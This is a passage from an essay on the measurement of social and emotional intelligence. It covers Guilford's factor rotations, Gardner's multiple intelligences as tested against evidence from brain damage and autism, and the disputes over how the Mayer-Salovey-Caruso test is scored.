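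This method is called Procrustes rotation, after the robber in Greek myth who stretched his guests or cut off their limbs to make them fit his bed. The researcher first writes down the loadings that the theory predicts, with high values for the tests that should measure a factor and zeros for the others. A computer then searches for the rotation that brings the actual loadings as close as possible to this target. The researcher checks whether the tests load on the predicted factors, and often counts a loading of 0.3 as enough.

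The three tests above show how easily a theory can pass this check. Suppose one psychologist thinks C measures the same ability as A, and another thinks it measures the same ability as B. C loads 0.57 on A's factor and 0.42 on B's, so both can claim support. If the second psychologist turns the axes another 10 degrees, C loads 0.52 on B's factor and 0.48 on A's, while A and B still load 0.84 on their own factors. The data have not changed, but C now seems to belong with B. With 105 angles to adjust, a researcher has far more room to make the factors fit a theory.

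In 1973 John Horn, one of the psychologists behind Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, and J. R. Knapp tested how much Guilford's results owed to this freedom. They generated random hypotheses about which tests measured which factors, and rotated data from Guilford's own research toward those targets. The random hypotheses received about as much support as Guilford's Structure of Intellect model had, so the model's agreement with the rotated data was not evidence for it.

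Guilford replied in the same journal in 1974. His general defense, already made in his 1967 book, was that relaxed rules are acceptable for exploring because the researcher can later design better tests and analyze them completely objectively. This is reasonable if the later analysis is objective, but rotating factors toward the theory's own predictions is not. Horn and Knapp answered with *Thirty Wrongs Do Not Make a Right*, a title which suggests that the number of Guilford's studies did not persuade them. In 1993, John Carroll also criticized Guilford's model, calling it "a somewhat eccentric aberration in the history of intelligence models".

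Horn and Knapp did not show that Guilford's factors were false. Rotation cannot make every result come out as planned, because it doesn't change the tests' positions relative to one another. Guilford reported several tests, such as Cartoon Implications, that loaded on a factor other than the intended one. But a few misplaced tests are weak support for his factors when random hypotheses do about as well.

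### What survives

Confirmatory factor analysis, which Day and her colleagues later used, is a better way to judge the model. *Guilford's Facet Theory of Intelligence* (1981) used it to compare Guilford's model with an alternative on seven data sets from his research. It tested each model with orthogonal (uncorrelated) factors and with oblique factors, which may correlate. The orthogonal models did not fit the data. The oblique version of Guilford's model fitted better than the oblique alternative, and its fit was acceptable in three of the seven data sets.

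This result gives Guilford's classification some support, but not his rejection of general intelligence. If the factors correlate, researchers can run a factor analysis on the factors themselves and may find a more general one above them. The g in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll hierarchy is derived this way. Guilford had anticipated this argument, saying that two factors may seem to correlate only because nobody has built a test of one that is free of the other. That is possible, but he would have needed purer tests to prove it.

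Chan's thesis is the more direct check on the behavioral abilities. Chan gave six of the group's tests to eighth-grade students near Montreal, along with reference tests of other abilities. Chan used varimax, which looks for simple structure by a fixed formula, without reference to any theory. The results showed evidence of a behavioral dimension, though it was less distinct than in the eleventh-graders. A single dimension is much closer to Thorndike's single social intelligence than to Guilford's six behavioral abilities.

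The tests improved on the George Washington test because they gave people faces, gestures and situations to interpret as well as words. Some evidence suggests that they share a behavioral factor, but this could partly reflect a shared method, since most of the tests ask people to choose between pictures. The division into six abilities depends mostly on the kind of analysis that Horn and Knapp discredited, and I see no good reason to accept it on this evidence.

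### Why the work stopped

At a convention in 2005, Landy reviewed this history, wondered why such a promising line of research had disappeared by the early 1970s, and referred to O'Sullivan, who was in the audience, as "that woman". O'Sullivan first answered that she "had a life to get on with". She later added that it had not been easy to be a junior researcher in the laboratory of a legend who came in every other week to meet his assistants.

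O'Sullivan also gave practical reasons. Computers filled buildings, and their programs could handle only 30 variables at a time, while her battery had 47 tests. Video equipment was clumsy and expensive, and good copies of photographs were very expensive too. Psychologists were more interested in observable behavior than in hidden abilities, and the leading ideas about emotion left little room for skill in reading it. Some researchers thought different emotions involved the same bodily arousal, and others thought their expression depended entirely on culture.

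She did not mention the dispute over rotation. She thought the times were wrong and nobody yet knew enough. She kept updating the norms and redrawing items for some of the tests, and later worked with the psychologist Paul Ekman on facial expression and detecting lies.

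## Gardner's interpersonal intelligence and the evidence from brain damage

Howard Gardner, a developmental psychologist at Harvard, avoided the dispute over rotation by giving factor analysis very little weight. In his 1983 book *Frames of Mind* he argued that people have several relatively independent intelligences, one of which deals with other people. He drew his evidence from neurology, child development, anthropology and the study of unusual talents. His strongest argument was that a brain injury sometimes destroys one ability and leaves the others intact.

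Gardner and Moran (2006), in *The Science of Multiple Intelligences Theory*, define an intelligence as a "biopsychological potential to process information" that people use to solve problems or make things their culture values. They count eight: linguistic, logical-mathematical, musical, spatial, bodily-kinesthetic, naturalistic, interpersonal and intrapersonal. People use interpersonal intelligence to process information about others and interacting with them, and intrapersonal intelligence to process information about themselves. Gardner and Moran regard empathy as an emotional capacity, not an intelligence.

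### Gardner's eight criteria

Gardner used eight criteria to decide what counts as an intelligence.

| Criterion | What Gardner looked for |
|---|---|
| Isolation by brain damage | Injuries that destroy the ability and spare others, or the reverse |
| Exceptional people | Prodigies and savants who excel in this ability alone |
| Core operations | A basic kind of information processing on which the ability depends |
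| Development | A path of its own from beginner to expert |
| Evolution | Plausible origins in earlier humans and other animals |
| Experimental tasks | Laboratory evidence that the ability works independently of others |
| Psychometric findings | Tests of it that correlate with each other and less with other tests |
| Symbols | A system of signs that expresses it, such as writing or musical notation |

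A candidate intelligence did not have to meet all eight criteria, and Gardner admitted that choosing one was more like an artistic judgment than a scientific assessment. He thought interpersonal intelligence met most of the criteria well. Infants bond with their caregivers long before they can talk, early humans had to cooperate to hunt, and religious leaders, politicians and therapists show what people with expert interpersonal skills can do.

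Gardner's psychometric criterion is close to what Campbell and Fiske required, and most social intelligence tests of the previous sixty years had failed it. Gardner discounted that failure because he distrusted the tests. Gardner and Moran want "intelligence-fair" assessments, which observe an ability in its natural setting. For interpersonal intelligence that setting is social interaction, and Gardner and Moran dismiss written substitutes as "ersatz".

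As part of his neurological evidence, Gardner contrasted two kinds of dementia. People with Alzheimer's disease lose much of their language, spatial ability and reasoning, yet they often stay well groomed and polite and apologize for their mistakes. People with Pick's disease, a form of frontotemporal dementia that damages the front of the brain, lose their social graces early.

### Single and double dissociations

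A dissociation is a case in which one ability is impaired while another is spared. A single dissociation, with no case of the reverse pattern, is weak evidence that the two abilities are separate, because one task may be harder than the other. Suppose that judging a social situation takes 80 units of some general mental resource and defining words takes 40. A patient left with 60 units after an injury will judge social situations poorly but still define words normally, although both tasks draw on the same resource.

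Damage to that one resource could not produce the opposite result, in which a patient loses the definitions but keeps the social judgments. Neuropsychologists therefore look for a second patient who shows this pattern. *Descartes' Error* (Damasio, 1994) defines such a double dissociation by location. Damage at one site disturbs the first function and spares the second, and damage at another site does the reverse.

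Even a double dissociation shows only that each ability needs something the other does not. A man without his glasses can follow a lecture but not read, and a man without his hearing aid can read but not follow a lecture. Both activities still depend on understanding language, and people who are good at one will usually be good at the other.

Gardner's comparison of two dementias doesn't establish a double dissociation, because it treats good manners as evidence of social understanding. Manners are habits that people learn in childhood and practise for decades, so an Alzheimer's patient who still apologizes may have little idea of what the other person is thinking. Researchers would have to test social understanding to show that it survives.

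### Patient EVR

Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a much more closely studied patient, EVR, in 1985. Surgeons had removed a tumor along with parts of his frontal lobes, on the underside above the eyes and on the lower inner surface. Afterward he could no longer meet his obligations at work or at home, and this was still true eight years later. His measured intelligence was superior, so people took him for a malingerer. Patients with damage to other parts of the frontal lobes did not change in this way.

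Damasio's book describes a patient called Elliot, whose history and test results match EVR's. When sorting a client's documents, Elliot would stop to read one of them all day, or spend an afternoon deciding whether to sort by date or by size. He lost his job, put his savings into a venture with a disreputable partner, went bankrupt and divorced twice. But he scored average or better on every part of the Wechsler intelligence test, and he easily passed the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which many patients with frontal damage fail because they can't switch to a new sorting rule.

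The obvious explanation was that the injury had erased his knowledge of how people behave. Jeffrey Saver and Damasio tested this and published the results in 1991. They gave him five tasks:

| Task | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Finding options | Suggest how to keep a spouse from getting angry about a broken flower pot | Same as the control group |
| Seeing consequences | Say what happens after a bank teller hands over too much money | Better than the control group |
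| Finding means to a social goal | Explain how someone new to a neighborhood came to have good friends there | No deficit |
| Predicting events | Choose the cartoon that shows the most likely outcome of a scene | Same as the control group |
| Moral reasoning | Decide whether a man should steal a drug to save his wife, and justify it | At or above the level of most American men |

The cartoon task has the same form as Cartoon Predictions, the best of Guilford's tests for seeing the implications of a situation. A psychologist relying on that kind of test would have concluded that EVR's social intelligence was normal.

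Damasio points out that four of the five tasks required Elliot to produce ideas but not to choose among them. At the end of one session, after listing many sensible options, Elliot said, "And after all this, I still wouldn't know what to do!" In real life, other people would also have reacted to whatever he chose, and he would have had to respond to them. The tasks also compressed time and presented almost everything in words.

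Damasio thinks Elliot made poor decisions because his emotions were flat. Elliot described the collapse of his life without distress and told the researchers that pictures of burning houses and injured people no longer moved him as they once would have. Damasio suspects that Elliot could not give different values to different options and so had no basis for choosing. Damasio later found the same combination of poor decisions and flat emotion in 12 other patients with similar damage.

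Blair and Cipolotti (2000), in *Impaired social response reversal*, describe a card game that tested this idea. Some packs paid large rewards but lost money overall. Healthy players learned to avoid these packs, and their skin showed a stress response just before they reached for one. Patients with this kind of frontal damage kept choosing the bad packs.

Gardner's theory gets less support from EVR than it first seems. There are three problems.

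- His trouble was not specifically social. He could not decide how to sort documents, and the card game involves no other people. The injury seems to have damaged decisions in general, which matter a great deal in dealing with people.
- What he kept is what Gardner calls interpersonal intelligence. He could process information about other people perfectly well. He had lost feeling, which Gardner and Moran place outside the intelligences. On Gardner's own definition, the injury spared interpersonal intelligence along with IQ.
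- His general intelligence may not have been fully intact. In 1995 John Duncan and colleagues described three patients with frontal damage who had superior Wechsler IQs but scored more than 20 points lower on a test of fluid reasoning. The Wechsler score depends partly on knowledge that people acquired before the injury. Elliot's success at card sorting and similar tasks counts against this explanation, though those tasks are not standard measures of g.

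The case is a better argument against relying on written social tests, because the man could say what a sensible person would do but could not do it himself. Healthy people also show milder forms of this gap.

### When understanding itself fails

Other patients do have trouble understanding people. *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* (2005) compares 20 patients with damage in roughly the same region as EVR's, nine with damage higher on the outer side of the frontal lobes, and 23 healthy volunteers. All three groups interpreted nonverbal expressions of emotion, and only the first did worse than the healthy volunteers. EVR's intact social knowledge may therefore be unusual, or the five tasks he was given may have been too easy or too verbal to detect a problem.

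Blair and Cipolotti's own patient, J.S., behaved much like EVR but was poor at recognizing angry and disgusted faces and at judging when behavior broke a social rule. They compared him with a patient who had similar problems with planning and control but no comparable change in social behavior. This comparison makes it harder to attribute J.S.'s conduct to poor planning.

Damage to the amygdala, a structure deep in the temporal lobe that helps process emotionally important information, also affects social understanding. Stone, Baron-Cohen and colleagues (2003), in *Acquired theory of mind impairments in individuals with bilateral amygdala lesions*, tested two patients on stories containing a social blunder and on photographs of eyes. Both patients had difficulties, and their mistakes did not cluster on the items that healthy people found hardest. The main weakness of a single dissociation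 is that patients may do worse on one task only because it is harder, and this pattern of mistakes is evidence against that explanation.

In *Impaired Recognition of Social Emotions following Amygdala Damage*, Adolphs, Baron-Cohen and Tranel found that patients with amygdala damage had more trouble recognizing social emotions, such as guilt and flirtatiousness, than basic emotions, such as happiness and anger.

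Brain damage can also impair one part of the ability and spare others. Heberlein and Adolphs (2004), in *Impaired spontaneous anthropomorphizing despite intact perception and social knowledge*, showed a patient with amygdala damage a short film of moving geometric shapes. Most people describe such a film as a story about characters who chase or bully each other, but this patient described shapes moving about. Her perception was normal and she knew the relevant social facts, but she did not apply that knowledge spontaneously. If knowing about people, reading their faces and thinking of them in social terms can each fail separately, the evidence from brain damage gives no particular reason to group them into one interpersonal intelligence.

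### Autism and false beliefs

Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith provided the best-known evidence of a specific social deficit in 1985. They wanted to know whether autistic children have difficulty with theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want. They used two dolls, Sally and Anne:

1. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves.
2. Anne moves the marble to her box.
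3. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble.

The right answer is the basket, because Sally doesn't know that the marble has moved. A child who points to the box has answered from their own knowledge. The experimenter also asked where the marble really was and where it had been at first. Every child answered both questions correctly, so the children who failed had followed the story.

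| Group | Children | Average verbal mental age | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autistic | 20 | 5 years 5 months | 4 (20%) |
| Down syndrome | 14 | 2 years 11 months | 12 (86%) |
| Typically developing | 27 | 4 years 5 months (actual age) | 23 (85%) |

The autistic children had the highest mental ages and did by far the worst, so a general intellectual delay can't explain the result. Researchers later added a control task in which a camera takes a picture of an object, someone moves the object, and the child has to say where it is in the picture. Autistic children generally do well on this task, although it has almost the same logical structure as the original, so their difficulty seems to concern beliefs in particular.

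But verbal ability still matters in tests of social understanding. Francesca Happé found in 1995 that typically developing children had an even chance of passing false-belief tasks at a verbal mental age of about four, while autistic children reached the same odds at about nine. Some autistic children may work out the answer by explicit reasoning. If so, the tasks partly measure general intelligence in those children.

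Williams syndrome, a rare genetic condition, seemed to complete the double dissociation. People with it usually have an IQ around 50 or 60 and are unusually friendly and interested in others. Early studies suggested that their theory of mind was spared. In 2000, however, Helen Tager-Flusberg and Kate Sullivan found that children with Williams syndrome did no better on false-belief tasks than children of similar age and IQ who had other intellectual disabilities. Friendliness and interest in faces turned out to be separate from understanding what someone believes.

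Developmental conditions such as autism don't directly show which parts of a typical adult mind are separate. EVR's brain developed normally before it was injured, so the abilities he kept probably worked as they do in other adults. An autistic child's brain develops differently from the start, and a child who pays less attention to people gets less practice at understanding them.

### Lesion maps of Vietnam veterans

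Individual patients show what can go wrong but not how often, so Aron Barbey, Roberto Colom and Jordan Grafman studied a large group of people with injuries in many parts of the brain. *Distributed neural system for emotional intelligence revealed by lesion mapping* (2012) reports their tests of 152 American men with focal brain injuries, all of whom had fought in Vietnam. The men's average age was about 58, so most had lived with their injuries for decades.

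The veterans took the Wechsler test, a personality questionnaire and the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso test, which measures emotional intelligence as an ability, using tasks with scored answers. The researchers compared the factors behind the scores and found that general intelligence and personality reliably predicted emotional intelligence. The University of Illinois News Bureau's *Researchers map emotional intelligence in the brain* describes the overlap as significant, but with 152 people a correlation of only 0.16 would be statistically significant, so the word doesn't show whether the overlap was small or large.

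To map the injuries, the researchers combined the men's CT scans and divided the brain into small cubes called voxels. For each voxel, they compared the scores of men who had damage there to the scores of men who didn't. They found that emotional and general intelligence depend on a shared network of frontal, temporal and parietal regions.

They then removed the part of the emotional intelligence score that intelligence and personality could predict. *Searching for the neural correlates of emotional intelligence*, a systematic review, reports that low remaining scores were associated with damage to the right orbitofrontal cortex, parts of the left parietal cortex and several tracts that connect distant regions. The orbitofrontal cortex, which lies above the eyes, is among the areas that EVR lost, and Elliot's damage was far greater on the right. Two very different methods therefore implicate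 a similar region, which is the best evidence in this literature that some part of emotional skill is separate from IQ.

*Multivariate lesion behavior mapping of general cognitive ability*, a study of 402 patients, found that general intelligence (g) depended most on connections deep beneath the left temporo-parietal junction, toward the back of the brain. This helps explain how a person can lose a lot of frontal cortex and keep a high IQ.

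The maps may overlap partly because of how the abilities are tested. The Mayer-Salovey-Caruso test, like IQ tests, requires people to read and follow instructions, so an injury that impairs language or attention will lower both scores. Neighboring areas also tend to be damaged together, which makes two abilities seem to share more of the brain than they do. The systematic review found only four lesion studies of emotional intelligence, and three of them used the same register of veterans, so the evidence comes from few independent samples.

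In a follow-up study of 144 patients, *Lesion mapping of social problem solving*, Barbey, Colom and colleagues (2014) tested how well people could solve everyday problems involving friends, family or work. Working memory, processing speed and emotional intelligence each helped to predict performance. Emotional intelligence therefore seemed to improve the prediction beyond the other two, which are parts of the IQ test, though Westfall and Yarkoni's warning about imperfect measures applies here. The brain regions involved again overlapped.

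### Why dissociations and correlations can both be right

A dissociation shows that an injury can damage one ability without the other. It doesn't show whether people who are better at one ability tend to be better at the other, which is what a correlation measures. For example, the lengths of people's left and right legs correlate almost perfectly, yet an accident can shorten one leg without changing the other. Such an accident would not be a reason to treat left-leg and right-leg length as separate traits and measure both in healthy people.

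A correlation can arise because the same genes, schooling or general health affect two systems that are physically separate. Injuries like EVR's hardly change the correlation. If IQ and social skill correlate 0.50 in a group of 151 people, and EVR joins them with an IQ 1.7 standard deviations above average and social skill two standard deviations below it, the correlation falls only to about 0.47.

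A high correlation between two abilities doesn't prove that they share a mechanism, so it can't refute Gardner's claim about the brain. But it does bear on the practical claim that interested Thorndike and his successors, that a social test would measure something in ordinary people that an IQ test does not. Gardner's most important criterion, isolation by brain damage, is the wrong way to test that claim.

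### Visser, Ashton and Vernon's test of the theory

Beth Visser, Michael Ashton and Philip Vernon tested Gardner's theory on ordinary people and published the results in the journal *Intelligence* in 2006. Visser describes the study in *Beyond g*, her thesis from Brock University in Canada. The 200 participants took two tests for each of the eight intelligences, a separate test of general ability and a personality inventory.

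If the intelligences were independent, tests from different domains should have been nearly uncorrelated. Instead the correlations were generally positive, and a factor analysis produced a large general factor. The results differed by domain:

- The musical tests, the bodily-kinesthetic tests and one of the intrapersonal tests did not correlate significantly with general ability.
- All the tests that Visser classed as purely cognitive did, and the interpersonal tests were not among the exceptions.
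- A mathematical reasoning test and a classification task from the naturalistic domain had the highest loadings on g, so the interpersonal tests loaded lower than these.

RIOT IQ's *The g factor vs Gardner's multiple intelligences*, an article from a company that sells intelligence tests, reports the published conclusion that each of Gardner's domains involved a blend of g and other cognitive abilities. This counts against the claim that interpersonal intelligence is independent, though it does not make the interpersonal tests equivalent to an IQ test. Such a blend would fit easily among the broad abilities of the Cattell-Horn-Carroll hierarchy.

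Gardner replied in the same issue that the study had missed the core of his theory. He repeated an objection he had long made to mental tests. RIOT IQ's *Are there multiple intelligences in the human mind* quotes him acknowledging that nearly all ability tests correlate positively. He did not take those correlations at face value, because he thought that most tests rely mainly on language and logic. In his view, someone good at both will do well on a written test of musical or social ability even with little of that ability.

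Visser, Ashton and Vernon defended their tests in a response. The battery covered a wide range of content and included nonverbal measures for most domains, so reading skill can't explain all of the overlap. That weakens Gardner's objection about language more than his objection about logic. Sorting pictures into groups is nonverbal but still requires reasoning, and a classification task had one of the highest loadings.

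The musical and bodily-kinesthetic results can support either side. Gardner could say that these tests came closest to measuring an ability in its own medium, and that they separated from g as his theory predicts. His critics could answer that keeping a rhythm or controlling one's movements is a sensory or motor talent, which few people had expected to correlate strongly with reasoning. Even if such a talent is called an intelligence, it is not evidence about social understanding.

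A set of live social tasks whose scores correlate well with one another but weakly with IQ would settle the matter. Scores on earlier researchers' staged encounters hardly correlated with one another, and Gardner's objection does not explain why.

### The exchange with Waterhouse

In the same year, the psychologist Lynn Waterhouse argued in *Educational Psychologist* that the theory had too little empirical support to guide teaching. She treated positive correlations among the intelligences as evidence against it. She also argued that Gardner's list did not match what neuroscientists had learned about the brain's processing systems.

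Gardner and Moran answered that the theory synthesized hundreds of existing findings and that one experiment or written test could not easily prove or disprove it. They compared it to evolution and plate tectonics, which became more plausible as evidence accumulated. Their comparison fairly describes how such theories develop, but plate tectonics also made specific predictions that geologists could have found to be false, such as the age of the sea floor at different distances from a mid-ocean ridge.

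It is harder to say what would count against the theory of multiple intelligences. Gardner and Moran grant that researchers could build tests for the core components of each intelligence and examine the correlations within and between intelligences. But they add that correlations between different intelligences might show how they interact in a person's profile. If so, low correlations between intelligences would support the theory, and high ones would be compatible with it.

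In the 1980s Gardner's colleagues developed Project Spectrum, an assessment he considered fair, which observed preschool children in activities such as movement and social interaction. Children as young as three or four showed distinctive profiles of strengths, but such profiles can appear even when abilities are not independent. If two abilities correlate at 0.50, about a third of people will still have scores that differ by at least one standard deviation, and measurement error makes the profiles look even more uneven. Gardner then decided not to take part in further testing, which he thought was expensive and likely to end in labeling children.

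Their better argument concerns the brain. They note that some psychologists credit infants and children with an intuitive theory of mind, and say that these psychologists might as well have called it interpersonal intelligence. The false-belief experiments support something of this kind, but they test one narrow skill. Equating that skill with the talent of a therapist or politician because both involve other people risks the jingle fallacy.

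Waterhouse replied later in 2006 that Gardner and Moran had offered no validating evidence. In her 2023 paper, *Why Multiple Intelligences Theory Is a Neuromyth*, she mainly objected that no researcher had directly looked for a brain basis for the eight intelligences, and that forty years of neuroscience had not found separate modules for different kinds of thinking. She reports that Gardner rejects the label because, he says, he never claimed that his theory was neurological. This denial is hard to reconcile with the criterion he placed first in 1983, or with his and Moran's description of the intelligences as "composites of fine-grained neurological subprocesses".

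## The Mayer-Salovey-Caruso test and the problem of the right answer

Gardner distrusted mental tests, but Peter Salovey of Yale and John Mayer of the University of New Hampshire wanted to measure skill with emotions as other intelligences are measured, using tasks with scored answers. Their paper *Emotional intelligence* (1990) described the skills of appraising and expressing emotions accurately, regulating them, and using feelings to motivate, plan and achieve. It treated emotion as information, whereas many psychologists had treated it as a disturbance of thought. Fear, for instance, signals a threat, and anger signals a blocked goal. Some people are better than others at reading these signals and reasoning about them.

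Mayer, Caruso and colleagues (2025) recall in *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2* that the 1990 article left open whether these skills formed a "coherent construct". By 1997 Salovey and Mayer had sorted them into four branches: perceiving emotions, using them to help thinking, understanding them and managing them. They then worked with David Caruso to build the Multi-Factor Emotional Intelligence Scale, published in 1999, and its successor, the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test, which the Vietnam veterans took. The first edition had 141 questions in eight tasks.

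| Branch | Task | What the test-taker does |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving | Faces | Rates how strongly a face expresses each of several emotions |
| Perceiving | Pictures | Does the same for landscapes and abstract designs |
| Using | Facilitation | Rates how helpful different moods would be for an activity |
| Using | Sensations | Compares emotions with sensations such as warmth |
| Understanding | Changes | Chooses the emotion that another one turns into as a situation develops |
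| Understanding | Blends | Chooses the emotions that make up a more complex one |
| Managing | Emotion Management | Rates how well certain actions would help someone keep or change a mood |
| Managing | Emotional Relationships | Rates how well certain actions would work on another person's feelings |

A vocabulary test's author can look up the right answers in a dictionary, but it is much less clear what makes an answer right when the question is how angry a face looks. The right answer might be what most people see in the face, what experts see, what the person felt, or what a theory of emotion predicts. Each of these gives a different answer key, and the same answers can score high under one key and low under another. Researchers therefore have to decide which key produces a score worth comparing with IQ before they can ask whether emotional intelligence is separate from general intelligence.

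### Credit for agreeing with the majority

The developers at first preferred consensus scoring, which credits an answer according to how many people in a reference group gave it. They argued that emotional expressions evolved as signals, so people in general should know what they mean. This argument is reasonable for questions that are settled by agreement, such as what a word means. But a man's level of anger is a fact about him, and the majority can be wrong about it.

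Suppose a photograph shows a man with a tight smile, and 55% of the reference group say he is not angry, 30% say he is slightly angry, and 15% say he is very angry. *Bias in consensus scoring, with examples from ability emotional intelligence tests* (Barchard and Russell, 2006) describes two common ways to turn such percentages into scores. In proportion scoring, the three answers earn 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15 points. In mode scoring, the most popular answer earns one point and the others earn nothing.

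If the man is furious and hiding it, the 15% who noticed get the least credit under either method. With proportion scoring, someone who guessed at random would average a third of a point, more than twice as much as the people who were right.

One such question would do little harm, but a longer test can have the same problem. A test could have 100 questions that each divide people 55/30/15, with the majority right on 80 and only the smallest group right on the other 20. Someone who reads every face correctly would earn 80 × 0.55 + 20 × 0.15, or 47 points. Someone who always gives the most popular answer would earn 55, the highest possible score, despite being wrong on 20 questions.

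Consensus scoring can still identify people who are bad at reading emotions, because they miss what most people see, but not people who are unusually perceptive, because their best answers look like mistakes. Hard questions are therefore nearly useless, since many people get them wrong. This may help explain why, as Moshe Zeidner and colleagues noted in 2001, the developers' test measured low scorers fairly precisely and high scorers much less so.

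Barchard and Russell show that mode scoring also penalizes small groups. Suppose 60% of women call a face slightly angry and 40% say it is not angry, while men's answers are the reverse. In a reference group of 700 women and 300 men, "slightly angry" gets 540 of the 1,000 votes and becomes the right answer. Women then average 0.60 on the question and men 0.40. With 700 men and 300 women, the averages would be reversed, although nobody's perception had changed. Barchard and Russell prefer proportion scoring because it reduces the gap to about 0.51 against 0.49, though they concede that it too favors the larger group when two groups disagree completely. They also point out that experts are a small group, which makes a key that always favors the larger group hard to justify.

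### The dispute over expert answers

An expert key can reverse the ranking. Suppose 20 experts look at the man with the tight smile, and two say he is not angry, five say slightly angry and 13 say very angry. These answers earn 0.10, 0.25 and 0.65 points, so the answer least popular with the public is now worth the most.

In 2001 Richard Roberts, Moshe Zeidner and Gerald Matthews examined whether this happens in practice. They scored the same people's answers to the Multi-Factor Emotional Intelligence Scale with a consensus key and with an expert key, for which two of the test's own authors had served as the experts. If both keys measured the same ability, the two sets of scores should have agreed closely. The overall scores correlated only 0.48, and the general factors extracted from the two sets correlated 0.26. The correlations ranged from 0.43 to 0.78 on three of the branches, but the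 correlation was 0.02 on perceiving emotions, the branch that includes reading faces, so a person's score on that branch under one key barely predicted their score under the other.

Roberts and colleagues called this "perhaps the most severe psychometric difficulty" with the test and thought that one of the scoring keys would have to be dropped. They doubted that emotional questions have objective answers. They thought a test scored by group agreement might measure conformity, and that the person who deserves to be called emotionally intelligent might instead be an artist who finds an original way to express an emotion.

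The test's developers, Mayer, Salovey and colleagues, replied in the same journal with *Emotional Intelligence as a Standard Intelligence* (2001), granting that two authors answering a long test were not an ideal panel. Peter Legree had earlier found that single experts are unreliable but that their pooled judgment moves toward the general consensus. For the new Mayer-Salovey-Caruso test, the developers therefore asked 21 members of the International Society for Research on Emotion to answer the questions, and credited each answer by the share of experts who chose it. They then scored more than 2,000 people by this key and by the general consensus, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.98.

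In a rejoinder, *Slow Down, You Move Too Fast*, the critics acknowledged the better agreement between keys but still considered the scoring problematic. I think they were right. The 0.98 comes from comparing two scorings of the same answer sheets, so it will be high whenever the experts and the public choose the same options in similar proportions. The two groups may do so because both are right, because the questions are too easy to need an expert, or because the experts share the public's mistakes.

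Antonakis (2015), a leadership researcher, makes a similar point in his critical essay *Emotional Intelligence*. He asks how lay people can do as well as experts if the test measures expertise, and what the 21 theorists were experts in. Knowing the research on emotion doesn't necessarily make someone good at reading faces, just as a linguist who studies grammar may be a poor public speaker.

Some evidence suggests that the experts did know more. *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT V2.0* (Mayer, Salovey and colleagues, 2003) reports that the experts agreed with one another more than the 2,112 members of the standardization sample did, particularly in areas where research gives clearer answers, such as faces. The two authors' key had failed badly on faces, so the size of the panel probably explains much of the earlier disagreement. But if the experts only agree more strongly on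 the same answers as the sample, the test still can't correctly score the man whose anger most people miss.

### The developers' defense of consensus

The developers also argued that experts on emotion should agree with the public, because they become experts by studying how people in general react. Physics is different because the way objects fall doesn't depend on what people think. Many people, especially children, think that heavier objects fall faster, and an experiment can prove them wrong.

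However, Mayer and colleagues gave an example that weakens their own case. Asked why Billy beat up Bobby, most people would say that Billy was unhappy with himself, but more recent research suggested that bullies tend to think well of themselves. A consensus key would take points from a test-taker who answered from this research. The developers replied that emotion researchers would hesitate to insist on the new answer, since findings in psychology are often contested and later reversed. In saying so, they conceded that some questions on such a test have no established right answer.

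The developers' best argument for using expert judges is a comparison with IQ tests. The Wechsler test includes open questions about the meaning of words or the reasons for social rules, and a team of judges decided how many points each type of answer deserves. If that is acceptable in an IQ test, it can't disqualify a test of emotional intelligence. But the Wechsler judges could check a definition against a dictionary, and the emotion experts had nothing as authoritative. The developers acknowledged this difference and expected it to shrink as schools began to teach about emotions and committees agreed on a body of knowledge.

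Mayer and his colleagues answered the charge that the test rewards conformity by arguing that most intelligence tests reward people for finding the accepted answer, which Guilford called convergent thinking. High scorers on an IQ test aren't necessarily conventional people, and a creative artist doesn't have to react to emotions in an unusual way. A composer has to know what most listeners will feel in order to move them with something new. This is a good reply if the accepted answers are right, but it doesn't show that they are.

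### Asking the person in the picture

The most direct way to find out how angry the man was is to ask him. Weis and Süß used this method, called target scoring, in their Magdeburg tests. If he says he was slightly annoyed, the 30% who chose that answer were right, and both the public and the experts in the example were wrong.

Like the people in the Magdeburg recordings, though, the man with the tight smile might not know or admit what he feels. He may also show anger in an unusual way, so that even an excellent judge of faces would misread him. Mayer and colleagues abandoned the method partly for this reason. It also works for only some kinds of question, because there is nobody to ask which emotions make up contempt or which feelings a landscape expresses.

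A test developer can avoid relying on someone's memory of what they felt by hiring an actor and telling them what to express. The Geneva Emotion Recognition Test, by Katja Schlegel and colleagues, uses short videos in which actors portray emotions while speaking meaningless syllables. The right answer is the emotion the actor was portraying, so the developers know it for certain and it doesn't depend on how many viewers choose it.

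Acted emotions may not resemble real ones. An actor wants the audience to recognize the feeling, while people in ordinary life often hide their feelings or don't show them clearly. An actor may also perform badly. If the developers try to remove bad performances by dropping the clips that few viewers recognize, they may also drop clips that only the best judges could read, and public agreement again decides what the test contains.

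### Answers from theory and research

A key can also come from a theory. In 2008, Carolyn MacCann and Richard Roberts, one of the critics from 2001, based the answers to their Situational Test of Emotional Understanding on appraisal theory. This theory holds that an emotion depends on how a person judges an event, such as whether they wanted it and who caused it. For example, people should feel relief when an unwanted event doesn't happen. "Relief" would be the right answer even if only 15% of people chose it, so this key can credit someone who sees what most people miss.

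MacCann and Roberts also wrote the Situational Test of Emotion Management, in which people choose the best response to an emotional problem. Appraisal theory explains which emotions arise but not how best to deal with them, so MacCann and Roberts went back to expert judgment for this test.

The Geneva Emotional Competence Test, which Schlegel published with Marcello Mortillaro in 2019, also relies on research for these questions. According to *How Multidimensional Is Emotional Intelligence?* (Simonet, Miller and colleagues, 2021), its answers to questions about understanding emotions come from appraisal theory. The answers about controlling one's own emotions come from findings on which mental strategies reduce negative feelings, and those about handling other people come from research on tactics such as compromise and accommodation in conflicts.

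A scoring key based on a theory assumes that the theory is true and that it applies to the case described. Mayer and colleagues object that researchers disagree about which theory is best, and that even a good one fits the evidence imperfectly, so some right answers will be marked wrong. Findings about which strategies work have a similar weakness. Compromise may work best on average but still be a mistake with a colleague who responds to every concession by asking for more, and a short description rarely gives enough detail to decide such a case.

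Antonakis objects that the existing tests measure knowledge about emotions without showing whether people can use it in real situations, a limit that no scoring key can remove. EVR, the patient with frontal damage, might well have earned full marks on the managing tasks.

### The second edition

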